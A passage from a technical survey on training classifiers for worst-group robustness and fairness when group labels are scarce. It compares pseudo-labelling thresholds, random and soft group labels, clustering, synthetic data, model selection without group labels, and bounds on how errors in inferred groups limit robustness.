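The unsupervised loss does not correct such an error. If the predictor gives a blond man a 96% probability of being a woman, his loss with the inferred label is $-\ln 0.96$, or 0.04, and training pushes that probability higher still. With his true label, the loss would be $-\ln 0.04$, or 3.2, and training would push the probability down strongly.

The remedy in SSA is to set a separate threshold for each group. Let $g_{\min}$ be the smallest group in the labelled data, here blond men. Its threshold stays at 0.95. For any other group $g$, the threshold $\tau_g$ is the smallest number that satisfies

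$$\lvert D_L(g)\rvert + \lvert D_U(g, \tau_g)\rvert \;\le\; \lvert D_L(g_{\min})\rvert + \lvert D_U(g_{\min}, \tau_{g_{\min}})\rvert,$$

where $D_L(g)$ contains the group's labelled training examples and $D_U(g, \tau_g)$ the unlabelled ones that the predictor assigns to it with a confidence of at least $\tau_g$. In the CelebA example the right-hand side is 4 + 712 = 716. The other groups can contribute at most that many examples each, so only their most confident ones get in. SSA recalculates the thresholds at every training step.

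Every group then contributed roughly 500 to 700 examples, and the share of blond men rose to 29.5%. But training used only about 2,400 examples, compared with over 105,000 under the fixed threshold.

| Recall of the gender predictor, 5% of the validation set labelled | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
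| Plus its own labels, fixed threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| Plus its own labels, group thresholds | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

The fixed threshold improved recall on the three larger groups but slightly reduced it on blond men, the only group that really needed improvement. The group thresholds raised recall on blond men to 75.7% but lowered it on the other groups.

This gain in recall comes with a large loss of precision. If the same rates hold on the whole training set, the fixed threshold puts about 940 men and 370 women in the inferred group "blond men", for a precision of 72%. The group thresholds add about 110 men but also about 1,300 women, and precision falls to 39%. The comparison of thresholds measures only the predictor's accuracy, so it doesn't prove that the group thresholds improve the final classifier. They evidently do little harm, since the final classifier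 had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for group DRO with true group labels throughout.

On CelebA, splitting the unlabelled data matters about as much as the thresholds. When a single predictor trained on all the unlabelled examples and then labelled them, recall on blond men fell from 75.7% to 71.7%, and from 83.6% to 76.3% with twice as many annotations. On Waterbirds, the split made almost no difference, but it made SSA slow, because each of the three predictors took 3 hours to train and the final model took only 2.3. On CelebA, the final model took 12 hours to train, and the predictors added half that time.

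The Waterbirds results also make the method look better than it would with annotations from the training set, because Nam and colleagues took the annotations from the validation set, which is balanced in Waterbirds but not in CelebA. When they used 10% of that set, the predictor trained on 58 images, including six of waterbirds on land. A random sample of 58 training images would contain 0.7 such images on average. With the extra examples, the predictor correctly identified the background for 94.6% of the waterbirds on land.

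SSA reached 89.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA when it used the whole validation set as the group-labelled set. Group DRO with true labels reached 89.2% and 88.5%. SSA's lead on CelebA is within the variation between runs.

Nam and colleagues also tested group thresholds on ordinary classification with few labels, using CIFAR-10 with 500 labelled images of the most common class and five of the rarest. Average accuracy over the classes was 86.1% with group thresholds and 65.6% with FixMatch, a standard method that uses a fixed threshold. However, the unlabelled images were evenly divided among the classes, which suits a rule that takes equally many examples from each class. Real minority groups are rare in the unlabelled data too.

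### Better use of few labels with FixMatch

FixMatch did much better as a group predictor. Like SSA, it uses its own confident predictions as labels, but it trains the predictor to give the same answer for an altered version of the image. The predictor can therefore still learn from an image whose group it is already certain about, because the altered version may be harder to recognize.

Sohoni and colleagues replaced BARACK's predictor with FixMatch on U-CIFAR10, still giving it the class label. With eight labelled examples per group, the results were:

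| | BARACK-Base | BARACK with FixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Group prediction, worst group | 42.9% | 83.7% |
| Final worst-group accuracy | 90.4% | 94.0% |

Group DRO with all true labels reaches 97.0%, so FixMatch closed just over half of the remaining gap. FixMatch nearly doubled the predictor's accuracy on its worst group, but the final model gained only 3.6 points because it was already fairly accurate without it.

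FixMatch used a fixed threshold here, although a fixed threshold had failed to help blond men on CelebA. One possible reason for the difference is that BARACK's labelled set had eight examples from every group, whereas SSA's had 71 blond women and four blond men. The altered images may also have helped. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Sohoni and colleagues call their test preliminary, and they chose FixMatch partly because it works especially well on CIFAR-10.

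### Random labels for uncertain examples

Both BARACK and SSA give every example the most probable group, even if the predictor is barely better than guessing. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, argue that a random label is better in such cases. Their method, Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL), has four steps:

1. Train a group predictor on 80% of the group-labelled set.
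2. On the other 20%, find the confidence threshold that best separates the predictor's correct answers from its errors.
3. Label each remaining training example with the predicted group if the confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise draw a group at random, with probabilities equal to the groups' shares of that class.
4. Train the final classifier on these labels with any method for group fairness.

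Group fairness here means that the classifier is equally accurate on all demographic groups within each class. It is measured by the largest accuracy gap between any two groups in the same class. A classifier can shrink this gap without improving worst-group accuracy, by doing worse on the better group.

The argument for random labels concerns how much one example contributes to the measured gap. Take a class with two groups. Let $\pi$ be the first group's share of the class, and $p$ the probability that an example $x$ belongs to the first group. If the classifier gets $x$ right, its contribution to the first group's accuracy minus the second's is

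$$P(x \mid y)\left(\frac{p}{\pi} - \frac{1-p}{1-\pi}\right).$$

Assigning $x$ to the first group amounts to setting $p = 1$, so its contribution becomes $P(x \mid y)/\pi$. A random label amounts to setting $p = \pi$, so the contribution becomes zero. The example still helps the classifier learn the class, but on average it contributes nothing to the fairness calculation.

Suppose the groups are equally large and the predictor gives the first a probability of 60%. Leaving out the common factor $P(x \mid y)$, the true contribution is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Using the predicted label changes it to 2, an error of 1.6, while using a random label changes it to 0, an error of 0.4. In general, the random label is closer to the truth when $p$ is below $(1+\pi)/2$, which is 75% for equal groups.

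When groups differ in size, the same formula gives very different thresholds. Men make up 5.7% of blond faces in CelebA, so a random label is better up to a confidence of 53% for a blond face that looks male and 97% for one that looks female. CGL applies a single threshold to both. By the same reasoning, it should require much higher confidence for majority labels, as SSA's group thresholds do.

The calculation also assumes that the predictor's probabilities are exactly right, and it treats each example separately. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller error for each example doesn't guarantee a smaller error in the overall gap.

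Their clearest result is on UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 portraits. The classifier assigns each face to one of three age ranges, and the groups are four ethnicities. Ten percent of the training images had true group labels. The fairness method penalizes differences between the groups' features.

| Group labels for the other 90% | Accuracy | Largest accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (these images left out) | 73.9% | 36.0 |
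| Random | 82.0% | 37.3 |
| Predicted | 79.2% | 35.8 |
| CGL | 82.2% | 27.3 |
| True | 81.1% | 24.0 |

CGL's labels were less accurate than the predictor's (75.2% against 77.7%) because CGL sometimes replaces a correct guess with a random label. But the classifier trained on CGL's labels was much fairer, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge the quality of group labels.

This improvement is unusually large. With two other fairness methods on the same data, CGL reduced the gap by 1.0 and 2.5 points compared with predicted labels, which is no more than the typical variation between runs. On CelebA, with gender labels for 1% of the images, it reduced the gap by 0.6 and 2.8 points with two methods and increased it by 0.3 with the third. Gender is easier to predict than four ethnicities, so CGL has fewer uncertain examples to randomize.

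Jung and colleagues also compared CGL with a method that discards uncertain examples. Discarding them lowered accuracy a lot when few group labels were available, because the model could no longer learn from their class labels. In another test, they added 73,377 faces with known ages but no group labels to a fully labelled UTKFace. CGL's labels for the new faces helped reduce the gap from 25.0 to 19.5 points, and accuracy rose by 0.9.

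Using the method unchanged with group DRO would be risky. A blond man whose label is uncertain would have a 94% chance of being labeled "woman", so the group of blond men could lose many of the members that are hardest to recognize.

### Leaving uncertain examples out of the fairness term

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, achieve something similar without random labels. They run their predictor several times on each example with random parts of the network switched off, use the variation in its answers to measure uncertainty, and enforce fairness only on examples with low uncertainty. They criticize an earlier method that draws random labels, because its results depend on how accurately it estimates the distribution to draw from.

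On most of their benchmarks, this gave a better balance of fairness and accuracy than enforcing fairness with everyone's true group labels. Kenfack and colleagues suggest that a classifier can hardly discriminate against people whose group is difficult to infer from the data, so a fairness constraint on those people would reduce accuracy with little benefit to fairness. They also found that classifiers trained only on examples with uncertain groups, with no fairness constraint, tended to be fairer, which supports this explanation.

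*FairSplit* (2026) provides more recent evidence that a missing group label does less damage than a wrong one. It tests a fair-training method on a version of CelebA and measures the difference between the groups in how often the classifier predicts the positive class. This difference was 52.8 points with ordinary training. With the fair-training method, it was 28.0 points when 30% of the training examples had their group labels removed, and about the same, 28.3, when only 10% had them reversed. Reversing 30% eliminated the method's benefit.

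In this experiment, removing three labels did about as much harm as reversing one. At that rate, it would be better to leave out an inferred label if its chance of being wrong is above one in three. This is a rough guide at best, because the experiment removed and reversed labels at random, while the examples a predictor is unsure about are not a random sample. In CelebA, many of them belong to the minority.

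### Soft labels and predictors trained for the final task

Another way to handle uncertainty is to divide an example between groups. PG-DRO, which Ghosal and Li proposed in 2023, keeps the predicted probabilities and computes the loss of group $g$ as

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \gamma_{ig}},$$

where $\gamma_{ig}$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is its loss. A face with a 60% chance of being a man's counts 0.6 towards the men and 0.4 towards the women.

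Soft labels alone don't make a rare group pure. Suppose the predictor gave each blond man in CelebA an 80% probability of being a man, and each blond woman a 5% probability. The 1,387 men would contribute a total weight of about 1,110 to the group "blond men", and the 22,880 women would contribute about 1,144, so more than half of the group's weight would still come from women.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, go further and stop training the predictor to predict groups. Their method has two levels, which it optimizes together:

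- The lower level fits the final linear layer of the classifier by group DRO, using the soft groups that the predictor currently assigns.
- The upper level adjusts the predictor, along with the classifier's features and the strength of group DRO, to reduce the worst-group loss on a validation set with true group labels.

An additional term keeps the predicted group sizes close to those in the labelled data. The predictor is therefore judged by whether its groups produce a robust classifier, and it doesn't need to be accurate. When Shen and colleagues replaced the group-size term with the usual loss for predicting groups, the results hardly changed.

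This fits the evidence from BARACK and CGL that more accurate group labels do not always give better final performance. The drawback is that an inferred group no longer has to match a meaningful category such as "blond men", so nobody can check it by looking at its members. The method also relies more heavily on the validation labels than SSA, which uses them only to train the predictor and choose settings, so the risk of overfitting them is greater.

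### Getting the first labels from elsewhere

The annotated examples can come from a different dataset. *FairLLaVA* (2026) tests this for chest X-rays whose demographic labels are missing. It applies predictors trained on two public collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, to two others. The AUROC for sex was 0.95 on one and 0.98 on the other, and the average error for age was 6 to 7 years. The AUROC for race was lower, at 0.89 on the one collection tested. Jung and colleagues warn that a group predictor may do worse when the new data differ from its training data, so a small annotated sample of the new data is still needed to check it.

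Vision-language models can replace the hand-labelled set if the spurious attribute is easy to describe in words. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) writes out the attribute's possible values as text, such as a land or a water background, and has the model match each image to one of them. This gives every training image a group label without any annotation.

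Such labels can be wrong too. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) found that, when demographic labels were unreliable, training directly on the groups CLIP predicted gave less fair results than keeping the existing labels and using CLIP only to estimate how often those labels were wrong.

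## Training and selecting a model with inferred groups

Once every training example has an inferred group, the usual next step is group DRO, which keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. Some newer methods instead use the groups to generate images, change the features or build a different kind of classifier. With any of these methods, training produces a different model at every epoch and for every combination of settings, and without true group labels nobody can measure which model has the best worst-group accuracy.

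### Hard and soft assignments

GEORGE, which clusters each class's embeddings, uses *hard* assignments. Each example belongs to one cluster and counts only towards that cluster's loss, even if it lies on the border of another. A *soft* assignment lets an example count towards several groups. Sohoni and colleagues base theirs on the weight from their theoretical analysis, which Bayes' rule turns into a ratio of two probabilities:

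$$\omega(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid y_c)} = \frac{P(c \mid x, y_c)}{P(c \mid y_c)}.$$

The weight is 3 if $x$ is three times as likely to belong to subclass $c$ as a random member of its class $y_c$. The weighted losses average out to the subclass's true loss because the density of the class cancels:

$$\int \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid y_c)}\,\ell(x)\,p(x \mid y_c)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,p(x \mid c)\,dx.$$

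In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 waterbird images are on land and 900 are on water, and the embedding shows only whether a picture looks mostly green or mostly blue.

| Embedding | On land | On water | Loss | Weight for "land" | Weight for "water" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 80 | 180 | 2.0 | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| Blue | 20 | 720 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 1.08 |

Green pictures make up 80% of the land images and 26% of the class, so their weight for "land" is 0.80/0.26, or 3.08. The weighted average loss is 0.26 × 3.08 × 2.0 + 0.74 × 0.27 × 0.1 = 1.62. The true loss on the land images is also 1.62 (0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.1), even though the weighted calculation doesn't identify which green pictures show land. A hard assignment would treat all the green pictures as one group, with a loss of 2.0, and 69% of the pictures in that group would be on water.

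Group DRO needs only a small change to use these weights. When it updates group $c$, it draws an example from the whole class and multiplies the loss by $\omega(x, c)$. PG-DRO treats its soft groups in nearly the same way, but divides by the sum of the predicted probabilities instead of a separately estimated share.

In preliminary experiments, however, Sohoni and colleagues found that hard clusters worked better, and they used them for all their final results. This is probably because the weights depend on estimated densities, and for a rare subclass even small errors in the estimates can badly distort the loss.

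### Generating images for rare clusters

Reweighting reuses the same few images, and a network can memorize 56 waterbirds on land without learning much about waterbirds. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, use the clusters to make new images instead:

1. Embed the training images with CLIP and cluster each class with affinity propagation, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
2. Give each cluster its own new word, and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the class name with the cluster's word.
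3. Merge clusters of the same class if their learned words are nearly identical.
4. Generate as many images as the training set contains, favouring small clusters, and train a ResNet-50 by ERM on the real and generated images together.
5. Generate a second set with equally many images for every merged cluster, and refit the network's last layer on it.

Step 4 gives each merged cluster a share of the generated images inversely proportional to its size, so a cluster of 25 images gets 40 times as many new images as a cluster of 1,000. Two of the Waterbirds clusters that pair a bird with the "wrong" background had 25 training images each. Merging matters because affinity propagation might split 1,000 similar images into 40 clusters of 25, each of which would look rare on its own.

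SAGE reached 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs. The table shows what each part contributes, with ranges covering three sizes of the synthetic balanced set.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| ERM with generic generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
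| ERM with SAGE's training images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| ERM, last layer refitted on the synthetic balanced set | 84.1–88.6% | 79.5–82.6% | 62.6–73.4% |
| ERM, last layer refitted on real balanced images | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Full SAGE | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the improvement comes from refitting the last layer. SAGE's new training images add only 4 to 5 points on their own, but generic images from the same generator add nothing, so the choice of images matters.

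The synthetic set's apparent wide lead over real labelled images on CelebA is measured against an unusually weak baseline. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% on CelebA by retraining the last layer on real images. Luo and colleagues ran this method once, without the repeated subsampling and weight penalty that the original relies on.

Changing the size of the synthetic set shifts worst-group accuracy by 3 to 11 points, and Luo and colleagues give no rule for choosing that size without group labels. In their comparison, SAGE has the best results among methods that use no group labels at all. The comparison leaves out ExMap, which reaches 92.5% on Waterbirds, and the tree of Garg and colleagues, which reaches 86.1% on CelebA.

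MetaShift is also a different kind of test. In its training images, cats appear only with sofas and beds, and dogs only with benches and bikes, so there is no minority group for clustering to find. Every test image shows a cat or dog with a shelf, so each class is a single test group and worst-group accuracy is the same as worst-class accuracy.

Luo and colleagues checked the clusters by clustering the training and validation images together and measuring how pure the clusters were in the spurious attribute. The last column, calculated from their group counts, shows the purity if each class is left as a single cluster.

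| Dataset | Clusters | Purity | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| MetaShift | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The CelebA clusters separate men from women, as the BiT clusters did. The Waterbirds figure is less impressive than it looks. On MetaShift the clusters contain about ten images on average, and random clusters of that size would reach roughly 65%, so an image's cluster gives little information about its background.

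### Changing the features

Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the images unchanged and remove the spurious attribute from their embeddings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Let Samples Speak* with a very simple form of clustering. They compute the mean embedding of each class, then treat examples that lie closer to another class's mean than to their own as the inferred minority of their class, and the rest as the majority.

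This works if the spurious feature is strong enough. In their model of the data, the core feature is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and the spurious feature is $+B$ or $-B$ and agrees with the class in a share $\rho$ of examples. The class means are then at $\pm((2\rho-1)B,\, 1)$. An example that breaks the correlation is closer to the wrong mean exactly when

$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1.$$

The spurious feature only has to be slightly stronger than the core feature ($B$ above 1.05) when $\rho = 0.95$, but more than 2.2 times as strong when $\rho = 0.6$.

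Li and colleagues next find a neutral centre for each class by averaging the means of its two groups, so that both groups count equally. Suppose the background coordinate is $+2$ on water and $-2$ on land. The ordinary mean is $+1.8$ for waterbirds and $-1.8$ for landbirds, but the neutral centre is 0 for both. The method then learns to rescale each coordinate so that every example moves towards its class's neutral centre. If a coordinate has the same centre for every class, the best rescaling shrinks it to a constant. This removes the background but keeps the coordinates that describe the bird, whose centres differ between classes. Finally, they train a new classifier on the rescaled features, drawing equally from the two inferred groups.

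Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.6% for ERM, 87.9% with the new features alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone and 91.4% with both. When Li and colleagues used random groups to compute the centres, accuracy was 74.0%, so the groups clearly contribute to the improvement. In the main results, averaged over ten runs, the method reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. Once the embeddings are available, the procedure takes a few seconds.

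The theory may not explain the Waterbirds result, though. Li and colleagues learned the rescaling on the validation images, which are balanced between backgrounds. If the class means come from the same images, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the condition above can't hold for any $B$. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases.

### Keeping the groups in the classifier

Unlike the classifiers described so far, the tree of Garg and colleagues still uses the groups after training. It splits each class into easy and hard branches according to the network's errors. A new image's class is unknown, so its branch can't be chosen by checking whether the first prediction was right. Instead, every final branch, or leaf, produces a score, and the leaf with the highest score determines the prediction. If that leaf is "hard waterbird", the prediction is "waterbird", with a guess that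 the image is unusual.

Each leaf builds on the features of the branch it came from. Hard leaves get an extra nonlinear layer because a simpler classifier got their examples wrong. An additional loss keeps the earlier branches accurate while the later ones train.

Garg and colleagues argue that specialized classifiers can be more accurate than any single classifier. In their Gaussian example, the core feature has strength 1, and a spurious feature of strength 2 points toward the correct label in one group and the wrong label in the other. The best single linear classifier ignores the spurious feature and misclassifies 15.9% of examples. Separate classifiers for each group can use the spurious feature in the direction that is correct for their group, which lowers the error to 1.3%.

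That gain depends on every image reaching the right classifier. But with two classes, knowing that an image's background is misleading is enough to identify the bird's class, so finding the right group is as hard as the original problem. The 14.6-point gap is therefore an upper limit, and a real tree can't be expected to come close to it. The more reliable benefit is that a user can see which predictions came from a hard leaf. Heatmaps of five random images per leaf highlighted the water for the easy waterbird leaf and the bird for the hard one.

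### Choosing the final model

Average validation accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing a model that does well on small groups, because they barely affect it. The CelebA validation set has 19,867 faces, of which 182 are blond men. Raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% adds less than half a percentage point to the average, and losing half a point on the other faces cancels that gain.

This is why many methods described as free of group labels, including JTT, still use group labels for tuning. In figures collected by Luo and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA falls from 81.1% to 40.6% without validation group labels, which is below ERM's. Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network, falls from 77.2% to 24.4%.

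Comparison tables often misreport whether a method used validation group labels. Li and colleagues list JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds as obtained without them, although Liu and colleagues used them to tune JTT. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), Ye, Zheng and Zhang mark JTT correctly but list LfF's 77.2% on CelebA as obtained without validation labels, while Luo and colleagues attribute the same number to tuning with them.

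To select a model without group labels, GEORGE assigns the validation images to the training clusters and keeps the epoch with the best *cluster-robust accuracy*, the accuracy on the worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on Waterbirds. By default, they reweighted the validation set so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the training set.

| How the epoch was chosen | ERM | GEORGE |
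|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (ERM) or cluster-robust accuracy (GEORGE), reweighted validation set | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| The same, validation set not reweighted | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| True worst-group accuracy | 68.8% | 83.8% |

With the validation set left unchanged, GEORGE came within half a point of selection with true labels. About 91% of the waterbirds on land fall in one cluster, but they make up only 19% of that cluster in the training data. If images fall into clusters at the same rates in the validation set, where land and water backgrounds are equally common, waterbirds on land make up about 82% of the cluster. The cluster's accuracy is then mostly the accuracy on waterbirds on land, which explains why GEORGE does nearly as well as selection with true labels.

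The paper's headline improvement of up to 22 points comes from this second setting (83.3% against 60.7%). The gain is 13 points with the default and 15 when both methods use true labels for selection. The calculation in the second setting uses no group labels, but the validation set is balanced only because Sagawa and colleagues knew the groups when they built it. Someone who sets aside a random part of the training data would be in the first setting. Sohoni and colleagues reply that training and validation data often differ in practice, but the difference need not be one that helps.

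Better selection can't rescue poor clusters. On CelebA, choosing the epoch by true worst-group accuracy raised GEORGE only from 53.7% to 54.9%.

Cluster-robust accuracy is also less useful for comparing methods than for choosing an epoch within one run. On Waterbirds it was 76.8% for ERM and 78.3% for GEORGE, a difference of 1.5 points, but true worst-group accuracy differed by 13 points. On CelebA the two differences were about equal, at 14 and 13 points.

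**Accuracy on the worst leaf.** Garg and colleagues choose their tree's depth and other settings in a similar way. They group validation images by the leaf that the tree predicts, combining deeper leaves under their second-level branch, then measure accuracy on each group and take the lowest. They accept a deeper tree if its lowest accuracy is within a margin of the best so far. For example, if the best value is 90% and the worst branch has 200 images, the margin is 4.2 points.

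They report that this number follows true worst-group accuracy closely on their benchmarks. However, it can miss a group the tree misclassifies, because the sorting uses predictions. If the tree called every blond man in the CelebA validation set non-blond, those men would make up only about 1% of the images in the non-blond branches and would hardly affect those branches' accuracy. uLA avoids this by defining its validation cells with the true class and a proxy for the attribute.

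Evidential Alignment, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs only class labels, not groups, for model selection. It splits the validation set in two, retrains the last layer of an ERM network on one half, and picks the settings by worst-class accuracy on the other half.

The retraining relies on the network's uncertainty. For each of $K$ classes, the last layer first learns to output an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$, and the uncertainty is

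$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k(x)}.$$

With two classes, $u$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when the total evidence is 18. Ye and colleagues then retrain the last layer on class-balanced samples, where an example the network got right has weight 1 and an example it got wrong has weight $u(x)$. Because $u$ can't exceed 1, an error never counts more than a correct prediction, and a confident error counts much less. This contradicts their description of the method as giving errors more weight. It also means that the improvement over ERM may come more from the class balancing and the fresh data than from the uncertainty.

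Worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds, 84.4% on CelebA, 74.5% on MultiNLI and 80.2% on CivilComments. Retraining on a validation set with balanced backgrounds again helps the Waterbirds result.

Worst-class accuracy mainly shows whether a model performs poorly on a rare class. Men make up 6% of the blond faces in the CelebA validation set, so a 40-point improvement in accuracy on them raises the accuracy of the class by 2.4 points. That is more than five times the effect on average accuracy, but changes in accuracy on the blond women can still hide it. Class accuracies can nevertheless be enough to select a model. BAM, another method that upweights a biased network's errors, can select its model by how evenly it performs across classes. In the results that Ye and colleagues list, using this criterion instead of group labels lowered BAM's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 71.2%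 to 70.8% and made no difference on CivilComments.

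## How errors in inferred groups limit robustness

Cluster purity barely distinguishes good clusterings from bad ones when the groups in a class are very unequal in size. If a class splits 95 to 5, putting every example in one cluster doesn't separate the groups at all but still gives a purity of 95%, so purity can only range from 95% to 100%.

This range is not very informative, as GEORGE's clusters on Waterbirds show. The cluster that Sohoni and colleagues found for waterbirds on land had a precision of only about 19%, so the purity of the waterbird class stayed at about 95%, the same as without clustering. Training on these clusters still raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points. The overall accuracy of inferred labels can be just as uninformative. Labelling every blond face in CelebA "woman" is 94% accurate but finds no men.

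### Low precision and low recall

Low precision means that majority examples fill up the inferred minority. If its precision is $\rho$, and the misplaced examples are typical of the majority, its average loss is

$$\rho\, L_{\text{min}} + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{maj}},$$

where $L_{\text{min}}$ and $L_{\text{maj}}$ are the losses of the true minority and majority. A low $\rho$ therefore hides the minority's high loss behind the majority's low one. Low recall leaves minority examples among the majority, where they hardly affect the average.

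The next table compares the two problems in an invented class of 1,000 waterbird images. The 950 images on water have an average loss of 0.1, and the 50 on land have an average loss of 2.0.

| Inferred minority | Precision | Recall | Its loss | Loss of the rest | Most weight the land images can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 land images | 100% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 10 land images | 100% | 20% | 2.00 | 0.18 | 100% |
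| 50 land and 200 water images | 20% | 100% | 0.48 | 0.10 | 20% |
| None (class left whole) | – | – | – | 0.20 | 5% |

The last column follows because group DRO raises or lowers the weight of each inferred group as a whole. If the inferred minority gets a share $w$ of the class's weight, and land images make up a share $\sigma$ of the rest of the class, then land images get a share $w\rho + (1-w)\sigma$ of that weight. As long as $\rho$ is larger than $\sigma$, this share can't exceed $\rho$, however long training runs.

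Recall doesn't affect that limit. With ten correctly identified land images, group DRO can put any amount of weight on land images, but it has only ten of them to learn from.

Recall matters more when the examples the group predictor misses differ from the ones it finds. Suppose 40 of the 50 land images show forests and 10 show beaches, and the predictor mistakes every beach for water. A classifier that is 95% accurate on the forests and 20% accurate on the beaches is 80% accurate on the true group but 95% accurate on the inferred one. Neither training nor validation on the inferred groups would reveal the problem.

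A simple bound covers all such cases, whichever examples the predictor misplaces. The accuracy of a classifier on an inferred group and on the corresponding true group can differ by at most

$$1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall}).$$

This holds because the overlap between the two sets, as a share of the larger set, equals that minimum, and only the examples outside it can make the sets' averages differ. In the beach example, the limit is 20 points and the actual difference is 15. For GEORGE's waterbirds on land, a precision of 19% allows a difference of up to 81 points.

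GEORGE's clusters also show that misplaced examples are not always typical. ERM was 76.8% accurate on its worst Waterbirds cluster and 63.3% accurate on the true worst group. If the worst cluster was the one for waterbirds on land, and its precision was 19%, ERM must have been about 80% accurate on the misplaced waterbirds on water. That is far below its overall accuracy of 97.3%, which makes sense because GEORGE clustered Waterbirds by distance from the decision boundary. These hard images raised the cluster's loss, so group DRO would give the cluster more weight than the formula predicts, but much of that weight would go to images outside the minority.

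### The guarantee for BARACK

For a trained group predictor, Sohoni and colleagues prove a bound that links its error rate to the final classifier. Let $r$ be the largest error rate of the predictor on any group, $q$ the share of the rarest group in the data, and $n$ the number of training examples. BARACK's Theorem 1 states that, with high probability, the worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

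$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right).$$

The proof takes four steps:

1. The predictor correctly labels at least a share $q(1-r)$ of the data as the rarest group. It wrongly adds at most a share $r$ from other groups. The wrong members therefore make up at most $r/(q(1-r))$ of the inferred group.
2. If no loss exceeds $B$, the loss of the inferred group differs from that of the true group by at most $3B\,r/(q(1-r))$.
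3. Estimating the loss from a finite sample adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{qn}$, which depends on the number of examples in the rarest group.
4. If every group's loss is off by at most $\epsilon$, the classifier that minimizes the largest estimated loss is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one.

Because of the division by $q$, even a low error rate can make an inferred rare group imprecise. If a predictor is wrong 1% of the time and the rarest group is 1% of the data, the inferred group can have as many wrong members as correct ones, which would make its precision only 50%.

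The bound is vacuous once $r$ exceeds $q$, because it then allows any loss up to the maximum. With the constants in the proof, it is already vacuous when $r$ is about a sixth of $q$. On Waterbirds, $q$ is 1.2%, and the predictor with 32 labelled examples per group had an error rate of 8.5% on its worst group. The class label helps, because examples wrongly assigned to a group can come only from the same class, but waterbirds on land are only 5% of waterbirds.

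These errors do not necessarily make the final classifier bad. The theorem guarantees that the harm stays below some level, but it does not limit how robust the classifier can be. If the predictor had its worst-group error rate on all the waterbirds without a true label, it would label about 141 of them as being on land, 54 of them correctly, for a precision of 38%. BARACK still came within 1.3 points of group DRO with all true labels.

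Three further results either replace $r$ with the number of group labels, $m$, or compare BARACK with simpler training. Corollary 1 covers BARACK-Base, and Corollary 2 covers BARACK with a semi-supervised predictor such as FixMatch. Both assume that a perfect group predictor exists. The last column uses the size of CelebA's training set, its share of blond men, and 400 group labels.

| Training method | Bound on the excess worst-group loss, without constants and logarithms | CelebA, 400 labels |
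|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with all group labels | $1/\sqrt{qn}$ | 0.03 |
| Group DRO on the labelled subset alone | $1/\sqrt{qm}$ | 0.54 |
| BARACK-Base (Corollary 1) | $1/(q\sqrt{m})$ | 5.9 |
| BARACK, semi-supervised (Corollary 2) | $1/(q\sqrt{n}) + 1/(qm)$ | 0.58 |

These numbers leave out the constants, so they are not losses and allow only a rough comparison. Even so, the guarantee for BARACK-Base is weaker than the guarantee for discarding every example without a group label. They differ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{q}$, which grows as the rarest group shrinks.

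Corollary 2 removes most of this disadvantage because its second term falls as $1/m$ rather than $1/\sqrt{m}$. It requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ group labels, about 400 for CelebA, and that altered versions of an image stay in the same group. The bound is still no better here than the one for the labelled subset.

In experiments the order is reversed. On U-MNIST with 32 labelled examples per group, BARACK-Base reached a worst-group accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 85.4% for group DRO on the labelled examples alone. The theory is pessimistic because it assumes that examples placed in the wrong group always have the most misleading losses possible.

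### Errors that do little harm

Corollary 3 replaces this worst case with random errors. It assumes that, among the members of a true group, an example's loss has nothing to do with the label the predictor gives it. The loss of an inferred group is then

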